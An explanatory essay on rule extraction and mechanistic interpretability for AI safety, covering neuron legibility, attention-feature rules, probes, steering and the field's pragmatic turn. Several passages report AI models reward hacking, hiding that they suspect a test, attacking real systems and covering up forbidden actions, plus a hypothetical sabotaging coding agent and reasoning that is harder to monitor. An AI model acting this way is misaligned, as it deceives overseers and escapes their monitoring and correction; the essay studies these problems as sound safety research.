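One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks mixed. Judged by its output, it has one job. A rule needs both sides, and here only the conclusion is simple:

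- If the text calls for the name of this password cracker, or of this Gospel's author, or of some other John, then "John" becomes more likely.

Finding one meaning for the output doesn't shorten the list of conditions. This may be one reason the new results look so much better than the old ones, which mostly came from rating the texts that made neurons fire.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A rule that uses one or two readable neurons as its condition would probably also perform worse than a trained classifier.

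### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* reports three objections to Cammarata's essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who wrote *AlgZoo*, said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

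These comments date from October, and the papers published in November have partly answered the charge that the claim was a hunch. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's figure, because someone could identify the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still know very little about how they produce an answer together. For example, identifying what several neurons do in *AlgZoo*'s 432-parameter network did not explain the whole network.

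A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models. For each one, it measured how many neurons have to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The largest models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but many more of them:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
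| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. For the largest model, a rule that mentioned every neuron needed for one token would have 286,000 conditions, too many for anyone to read even if every neuron had a perfect label. Individual neurons may still be legible, and inneratom-ai plans to test that separately.

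The post also reports a result that casts doubt on how much of the clarity comes from the neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the tokens as when the model did. Inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire used, where sorting depends much less on the token's identity.

Superposition could also be absent from neurons but present elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where compression is needed far more. Linsefors argues that superposition in every part of the model would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. If Linsefors is right, rules about feed-forward neurons could use single neurons as predicates, but rules about attention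 would still require separating features, because attention heads read from the residual stream.

### Legible units don't supply the rules between them

Extracting rules requires naming neurons or features and determining how they affect one another. The weights are the obvious place to look for these effects, since they stay the same for every input, but they can mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026) explains that even with a perfect dictionary of features, superposition leaves traces in the weights that connect them.

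The cat, chair and bread example shows how this happens. Suppose a later neuron should respond to cats, so it adds the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and turns on above 1.5. A cat gives 1 + 1 = 2. A chair activates neuron 1 and bread activates neuron 2, so each gives 1. Calculating the connections between features would therefore give a link of strength 2 from "cat" and links of strength 1 from "chair" and "bread". The two weaker links are by-products of the shared neurons and have no effect when only one concept is present. But the description must still include them, because a text that mentions both a chair and bread gives 1 + 1 = 2 and turns the neuron on by mistake.

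The short rule "if cat, then on" describes what the later neuron is for, but a faithful rule also has to include "or if chair and bread". Thousands of features form millions of possible pairs, and most of the weak links between them may never matter on ordinary text. Researchers can't tell from the weights alone which links matter, so they also need data or interventions.

### Rules for attention features

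Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to extract a language model's own rules over features, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small, and used existing autoencoders for the features that enter each head. They then looked for rules that predict when an output feature is active.

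Two scores determine a rule. The value score measures how strongly an earlier feature promotes the output feature if the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly a feature at the current position draws attention to that earlier feature. For one output feature in the first layer, the scores include these:

| Earlier feature | Value score | Current feature | Attention score | Product |
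|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If" | 0.139 | "then" | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| "If" | 0.139 | "you" | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| "Both" | 0.108 | "én" | 0.076 | 0.0082 |

The pair with the highest product gives the rule "if the text contains 'If' and the current token is 'then', the feature is active". Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule because any number of tokens can come between the two words. The rule explains most of what this feature does. Other features need a long list of pairs joined by "or".

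A dictionary of 10,000 features has 100 million pairs, which would take too long to check. The method keeps the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. It ranks these 10,000 pairs either by the product of their two scores or by how much a small change to each pair's attention score would change the output feature on sample texts. The second ranking found more of the active cases with fewer pairs but produced more false alarms.

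An absence rule describes a feature that turns off when something else is in the text. One feature responds to the end of a web address, with "://" as the earlier token and "com" as the current one, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. This works because the attention weights at each position must add up to 1. In an invented example, "://" has an attention score of 3 and a value of 1, and two other tokens have scores and values of 0. The head gives "://" 91% of its attention, so the output is 0.91. Adding "twitter", with an attention score of 4 and a value of −0.2, takes 71% of the attention and leaves 26% for "://", so the output falls to 0.26 − 0.14 = 0.12. A second "twitter" pushes the output just below zero, which turns the feature off.

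People who interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it will usually miss such a rule, because those texts rarely contain the suppressing word. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a suppressing token to the start of texts. Activation fell as they added more copies. The paper gives different figures for the share of features that have suppressors, from over a quarter to a majority. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain a suppressor.

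They also found a few counting rules. One feature in the first layer, for example, becomes more active when "games" appears several times. A plain skip-gram rule can't express this, because it tests only whether a word is present.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules than those in early layers, and the rules still described them less well. In the first layer, every input feature corresponds to a token, so each rule is about words. Later features depend on earlier features, and replacing each earlier feature with its own list of rules would make the description many times longer, as it did in DeepRED.

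The test was also lenient because, for each feature, it used only the 100 texts with the highest activations and 100 random texts with an activation of zero. A list of rules could do well on these and still fail on the many texts that activate the feature weakly. The rules also don't explain what the output feature means or what the model does with it, so they describe only one step of the computation.

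Friedman and colleagues suggested learning features for attention, because autoencoders trained to copy activations may not find the best units for it. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) does this for GPT-2. Separate networks learn features for the queries and keys that determine attention, and others replace the feed-forward layers and the information that attention moves. About 10 to 20 query or key features are active for each token, with more in later layers. This covers more of the model than the 2025 method, but it traces the features behind a chosen behaviour rather than producing general rules.

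### A rule in a production model

Attention can produce rule-like behaviour in larger models too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two possible answers, that Claude 3.5 Haiku always answered correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

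The researchers traced this to an interaction between features that detect harm, which are active earlier in the text, and a refusal feature, which is active at the position where the model answers. Together they make certain heads attend less to the correct answer. The rule can be written as "if the text suggests harm and the refusal feature is active, then attend less to the correct answer". Subtracting the refusal feature from the activations raised accuracy to 93%.

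This intervention supports the rule, which also has the form safety researchers would want because a person can name both of its conditions. However, people had to design the dataset and guess where to look, and the rule covers only one artificial situation.

### Imposing rules instead of extracting them

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle et al., 2025), by contrast, starts with rules that a person has written. It links sparse-autoencoder features to named concepts and treats each concept as true when its features are active enough. A logic engine then applies the rules. For example, it can conclude "Golden Gate Bridge" from "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", even though no feature represents that bridge. The system then strengthens or weakens features to push the model towards the conclusion.

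A concept can correspond to one feature, a weighted group of features, or a small decision tree over features. Labelled examples determine the choice of features and the thresholds. Helff and colleagues tested the system on one layer each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Llama alone | Llama with rules | Gemma alone | Gemma with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
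| Five-step deduction (PrOntoQA) | 50.3 | 95.3 | 47.9 | 93.5 |
| Matching colours to flags, colours named | 41.0 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 93.7 |
| The same, colours described by similes | 29.7 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 86.0 |
| Hard problems in varied language (ProverQA) | 36.8 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 69.6 |

The similes are phrases such as "colored like a tomato" in place of "red". The high scores in that row suggest that groups of features can detect a concept even when the text doesn't name it, which would make them useful as predicates.

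We can learn much less from the scores about how the models reason. In these tasks the rules come from the question, and the logic engine does the deduction. On five-step problems, Llama alone did no better than guessing. Its answers must differ from the combined system's on at least 45% of the questions, so the rules can't faithfully describe what Llama does by itself. The rules can also be factually wrong without the system detecting it. For example, the Golden Gate rule would misname San Francisco's other large bridge.

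On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless text in 14 categories, the user's rules are as simple as "if terrorism, then unsafe". The version with decision trees reached 83.0% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of text, compared with 57.9% for single features without the method. These trees are extracted rules of a sort, since an algorithm learns them from activations. But they predict the labels people gave the text, and the model may not use the same information to respond.

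### Small programs among many facts

Induction heads, which the D-RASP program for copying reproduced, are the clearest example of a short program inside a language model. Circuits of neurons are other candidates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from neurons need no more units than circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for each token, but the two figures measure different things, because a few neurons can decide between "is" and "are" while many others make either word possible.

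Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. To find the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model can first retrieve Texas and then Austin. They found small groups of neurons for the separate steps. The method itself fits in one line:

capital(state(city))

The rule is short because it leaves out the facts. No formula generates the state from the city's name, so a complete description needs a table with an entry for every city the model can match to its state. Writing that table as rules about neurons would be even harder. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model retrieves the fact through several paths. The neurons on those paths generally represent related concepts, so a person can interpret them, but describing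 a single fact would still take many conditions.

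## Why do safety researchers seldom extract rules?

Rule extraction is an active research field, but few people who work on the safety of large models use it. Safety teams mostly test models' behavior, monitor models in use, and extract simpler information from their activations.

### What current safety work relies on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Four arguments support this claim, drawing on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of the finished models. Each argument alone concludes only that such misalignment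 is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Other claims rely on monitoring, on sandboxes that limit what a model can reach, and on reviews of code changes. No heading in this part of the report mentions extracted rules, automata or programs.

The August report also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from Anthropic's earlier "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company revised its estimate because of how models had behaved, not because of a discovery about their internal workings.

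Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives an example of the tests companies run before a release. Testers had the model plan and carry out a simulated covert influence campaign. They gave the same task to a version with reduced safety training, presumably to see what the model could do without its safeguards. That version was more capable than the previous Opus model.

Something like rules fits more easily into research agendas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as dividing a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Such a proposal could be written as a rule. The entry on reverse engineering in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* likewise includes formal descriptions of what a model's components compute. But much of the effort goes into "pragmatic"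 interpretability, which applies light tools to specific safety problems and does not attempt complete reverse engineering. The review estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on it.

### Cheaper ways to read activations

The most common light tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect texts with and without some property, record the activations of one layer, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the following score is positive when the property is present:

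score = w · activations + b

A probe is in effect a rule with a single oblique condition: if the weighted sum of the activations exceeds a limit, raise an alarm. Nobody can read a condition that combines thousands of activations, but a monitor can be unreadable as long as it uses little computation. For a layer with 5,000 activations, the weighted sum takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations. A model that uses 10 billion weights for each token needs roughly 20 billion operations per token, two million times as many.

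Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The paper reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that the probes detect it in real time. A readable rule would have to compete with such probes. Readable neurons, which need no further training, usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers do.

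A probe can also learn the wrong thing. If most examples of cheating in its training set involve editing test files, it may respond to test files in general. A rule with named conditions would make this mistake easier to notice, if the names were accurate.

Steering is a similarly simple way to change a model's behaviour. Researchers average a layer's activations on texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average on texts that don't. They then add the difference to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model runs. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has described how steering proved more effective than complex methods (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, talk, December 2025).

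When researchers need more than a score, they can train a language model to describe an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They also trained a second copy of the model to reconstruct the activation from the description, and rewarded both copies when the reconstruction was close. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with access to such descriptions also did better than agents without them at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

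This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could contain false details and still help the second copy reconstruct the activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. A description also covers only one activation at one point in a text. "The model suspects a test here" is useful to an auditor, but unlike a rule, it doesn't specify which other inputs would have the same effect.

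| Method | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | What does the model do in this case? | Other cases may differ, and the model may notice the test |
| Written reasoning | Why did the model do this? | The model may leave out what mattered |
| Probe | Is a known property present now? | It may respond to something that merely accompanies the property |
| Description in words | What does this activation represent? | Some details may be false |
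| Extracted rule | On which inputs will this happen? | It is hard to find, name and check |

Behavioural tests can fail to answer a question that depends on how a model works. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, even though the models did badly on questions about the subject. Some methods seemed to work like a backdoor, where a trigger in the input changes the model's behaviour. That is a rule, roughly "if the text is about this subject, then suppress the answer". Shone and Dunlap found it by comparing neurons in the original and altered models, without extracting a general set of rules.

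### Written reasoning is becoming less useful

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is often the easiest way to investigate what they did, though this has never been fully reliable. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning is a poor guide to what happens inside a model, and calls for deeper checks of the mechanism.

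Monitoring a model's written reasoning may also be getting less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, that this was unintentional, and that the model's thinking has not moved to a hidden layer. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

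This weakens one argument against rule extraction, because an alternative that takes no extra work is becoming less useful. So far, however, the change has mainly increased interest in other methods that read activations. Lindsey says it makes monitoring internal activations more urgent, and probes and natural-language descriptions of activations are already used for this on production models. The amount of activity to monitor also favours methods that take little compute. Mills reports a researcher's view that AI agents now generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor it without more AI.

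### The pragmatic and ambitious visions

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) made it a policy to prefer methods that take little effort. They announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for the safe development of artificial general intelligence. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, experiments that stand in for the real problem and give a clear result, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

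Nanda and colleagues recommend trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning first, and designing something more complicated only when these fail. They call this principle "method minimalism". Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but Nanda and colleagues advise them to set a time limit and then validate what they find on a proxy task.

Under this policy, rule extraction would have to let researchers answer a safety question that they can't answer with a probe or a few well-chosen prompts. Researchers have seldom tested it this way. Most of its benchmarks are puzzles, medical records, photographs of rooms or formal languages, and studies usually compare one extraction method with another.

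Nanda's reasons go beyond the resources required. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarised Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" because there is no visible path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. The Alignment Research Center's failure to fully explain even a tiny network, with 432 parameters, supports this view.

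*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of the team behind the weight-sparse transformers, rejects this verdict and sets full understanding of neural networks as the goal. It cites increasingly simple and faithful circuits as progress, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening. The unlearning results are a good example, since two models can give the same wrong answers when only one has lost the knowledge.

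Another objection, made in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful. Newton and Darwin could not have explained the benefits of mechanics or evolution before they had the theories, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it gives no reason to prefer extracting rules to other kinds. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by a downstream metric and calls the approach "quietly broken". A tool can improve a metric without improving anyone's understanding, though improving the metric may be enough if the tool is a monitor.

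A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward the pragmatic side. It used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but Lindsey reports that it now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has spent much of its recent effort investigating incidents, such as cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

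The shift also changes the kind of explanation researchers need. Transformer Circuits Thread describes the ambitious hope as reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a particular server needs to explain only that event. Identifying the facts that influenced the model may be enough, even if nobody can state a rule for all servers.

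Cammarata also offered new support for the ambitious side in October 2026, concluding that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than feared because most neurons in current models seem to be legible. If so, researchers who want to write rules will at least have better predicates to start from.

### Partial rules and rare cases

Safety researchers often care about events too rare to affect fidelity much. Suppose a coding agent takes a million actions a day, and one in 100,000 is sabotage. It commits sabotage ten times a day, but the rule "the agent never commits sabotage" still has a fidelity of 99.999%. Someone who checked the rule on 10,000 random actions would have about a 90% chance of finding no exception.

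Extraction methods can make this worse, because they often shorten rules by dropping uncommon conditions. NeuroLogic deleted activation patterns that occurred in very few images of digits, and FOLD-SE-M requires each rule to cover a minimum number of examples. Both choices are sensible for summarising typical behaviour, but if one training example in 100,000 shows the sabotage, the rule for it will be among the first removed.

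The same objection applies to methods that take less work. A behavioural test can't reveal a failure that none of its cases trigger, and a probe may not detect a kind of misconduct missing from its training data. Some forms of rule extraction do better. When Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples on a recurrent network, they found a mistake about email addresses that ordinary tests had missed. The rules for GPT-2's attention features also revealed suppressor words that are easy to overlook. Searching for exceptions seems more promising for safety than compressing typical behaviour into a few rules, but nobody has shown that the search can work on a large model's behaviour as a whole.

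### Networks built for reading

Developers could build networks that make rules easy to extract, but such networks have not matched the abilities of ordinary ones, as Sharkey and colleagues also note. Weight-sparse transformers are estimated to cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones, so the equivalent of a $100 million training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Safety researchers mostly study the models that companies deploy, and studying a much weaker readable network would not answer their questions about those models.

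The forum discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* began with a more flexible design called HOUDINI. HOUDINI searches for a program that combines small neural networks using standard operations, such as applying a function to every item in a list. A person can read how the networks fit together, even if each network remains opaque.

Participants gave two main reasons why safety researchers pay little attention to neurosymbolic designs. The first was that nobody knows of one that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. The participant who said this also thought it a big mistake that so little alignment research goes into finding one. The second reason was competition. A participant put the share of venture funding that goes to existing approaches at 77%, and doubted that a new company could reach general AI by a different route before the big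 laboratories did. Such a company might do better to show that its method works, is safer and causes only a modest delay, and then persuade a leading laboratory to adopt it.

Another participant disagreed that money would be the obstacle and expected investors to support a design with strong safety guarantees. Both could be right, since a company could raise enough money to start and still fall behind. No such design exists yet, so the disagreement is hypothetical for now.

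### Casper's charge of isolation

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that safety researchers were neglecting a large body of relevant earlier work. A survey of interpretability that Casper co-wrote had 21 subsections on methods. Only one was about circuits, the safety community's main interest, and only four drew a significant part of their material from that community. Casper had also heard senior researchers advise newcomers to start projects rather than read much of the literature.

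The argument about program synthesis divides mechanistic interpretability into proposing how a network works and testing the proposal. Casper considered the testing easier. Proposing a mechanism amounts to writing a program, either to match the network's inputs and outputs, which is program synthesis, or from the network's structure, which resembles translating one programming language into another. These approaches are nearly the same as pedagogical and decompositional extraction, respectively.

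Program synthesis does not scale well to large problems, and translation is difficult even between Python and Java, which were designed to be readable. Casper thought researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing tasks whose programs a person could easily guess. But there is little reason to train a network if a person can easily write the program. Casper concluded that interpretability would need automatic ways to generate hypotheses to be of much practical use, and pointed to existing work that extracts decision trees and short programs from networks.

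Several respondents accepted the complaint about isolation but disputed the rest. One said that interpretability might require program synthesis but that this was "far from obvious", and noted that toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones. Casper answered that toy work should eventually produce competitive tools, and that six years of circuits research had shown no clear trend toward this. Another respondent asked why the argument left out the comparison with reverse engineering compiled software, which interpretability researchers had already discussed. Casper thought this comparison had produced analogies but no methods.

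Others defended using different names for the same idea, because a second group may see the problem in a new way. One person replying to a related post thought that full automation was too high a standard, and that the human work only needs to grow much more slowly than the network.

Casper also admitted that neurosymbolic methods had not scaled or been very useful for practical problems, which weakens the charge of neglect. Safety researchers who had read all of this literature might still have decided against using these methods, because DeepRED's rules multiplied quickly and few methods could handle large networks.

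Isolation explains less now than it did in 2023. Since then, researchers who know the work on interpretability have used MIPS and D-RASP to extract programs from trained networks. Eric Michaud, who led the work on MIPS, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Casper, Max Tegmark and others. Researchers have also begun to automate hypothesis generation, as Casper wanted, but the hypotheses are mostly in ordinary language. For example, the AI agents that described neurons in a Qwen model wrote short phrases rather than programs.

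### Do symbols help if nobody knows what they mean?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth questions whether symbolic descriptions are as clear as they are reputed to be. The paper's example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand because of its word labels, which the mathematics doesn't use. Replacing "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings leaves every calculation unchanged, but the reader no longer knows what the model is about.

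Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal parts with things in the world. Checking whether a node labelled "tree" represents trees is the same problem as working out what a neuron represents. A label may even do harm by making people think they have already solved the problem. NeSyFOLD's image rules have this weakness, since their accuracy is no evidence that the filters' names are right.

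A researcher in program synthesis replied that a decision tree extracted from a network is clearly easier to understand than the network, since a person can trace each decision through the tree. Another commenter explained the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of interpretability. In this account, symbolic models are better for knowing how the internal parts combine to produce the output, but they have no built-in advantage for the second kind, grounding.

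A model's size also affects how easy it is to understand. A commenter who agreed with Wentworth's main point still thought the title too strong, because a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000. But neither a trillion-parameter model nor a quadrillion-parameter one would be readable. Other commenters mentioned game engines and epidemic simulators as large symbolic models that remain understandable. However, people wrote those programs piece by piece and chose the variables, whereas a rule extractor has to find variables in a network that nobody designed.

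Wentworth's argument is weaker when the inputs already have meanings. In a D-RASP program that copies a string, every variable comes from tokens and positions, so a reader can work out what each one contains. A proof about a network's inputs and outputs also doesn't require labels for its internal variables. Gopinath and colleagues could prove facts about an aircraft collision-avoidance network because its inputs were measured quantities such as distance and speed.

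The argument is stronger for the concepts that matter most in safety. A language model's inputs are tokens with known meanings, but "deception" is not a property of any token. Casper considered detecting deception almost the same technical problem as detecting a backdoor, because in both cases a model behaves differently when it recognises certain cues. One reply objected that what counts as deception depends on how the model reasons, and that deceptive behaviour may not look very different from honest behaviour. A rule such as "if the model is unobserved, then it deceives" would help only if researchers could reliably identify both conditions.

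### From networks to code that people can prove safe

In 2023, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a much larger role for extraction. They wanted developers to let a neural network discover an algorithm, then extract that algorithm as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a precise specification. People would then run the code instead of the network. An AI system that nobody trusts could do most of the extraction and proving, because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A small, reliable program can reject any proof that contains a mistake.

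If the extracted code provably does what people want, the objection that it may not match the original network no longer matters. MIPS was a first attempt at the extraction step, but it worked only on small tasks. Nobody has extracted a program that could replace a large language model.

The proof step, meanwhile, now takes much less work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, an October 2026 report from Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it found. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected AI to make such proofs practical, and the evidence now supports that prediction.

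However, a software library is already code. Programmers divided it into functions, named its variables, and can change a faulty line and try the proof again. A trained network has no lines of code to change, so easier proofs help only after someone has extracted a program from it. They do make extraction more worthwhile, because a program that once needed years of expert work to verify might now need very little.

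Proofs also require an exact statement of what should be true. Memory errors can be defined exactly, as a program reading or writing memory that it shouldn't. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash from such an error on any input up to a set size. Nobody has defined "never helps anyone build a weapon" precisely enough for a proof checker to apply it to every possible conversation. Casper also doubted that interpretability would help much with such guarantees, because small, often imperceptible changes to an input can make networks behave in unexpected ways.

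Developers can gain some of the benefit of extracted rules without extracting any. If an AI system writes software to control a pump, they can require a proof that, under a stated model of the pump, the pressure never exceeds a safe limit. They then need to trust the specification and the proof checker, but not the AI that wrote the software. This works only when the AI writes code that has a clear specification, so it would not help with a model that gives medical advice or negotiates with a customer.
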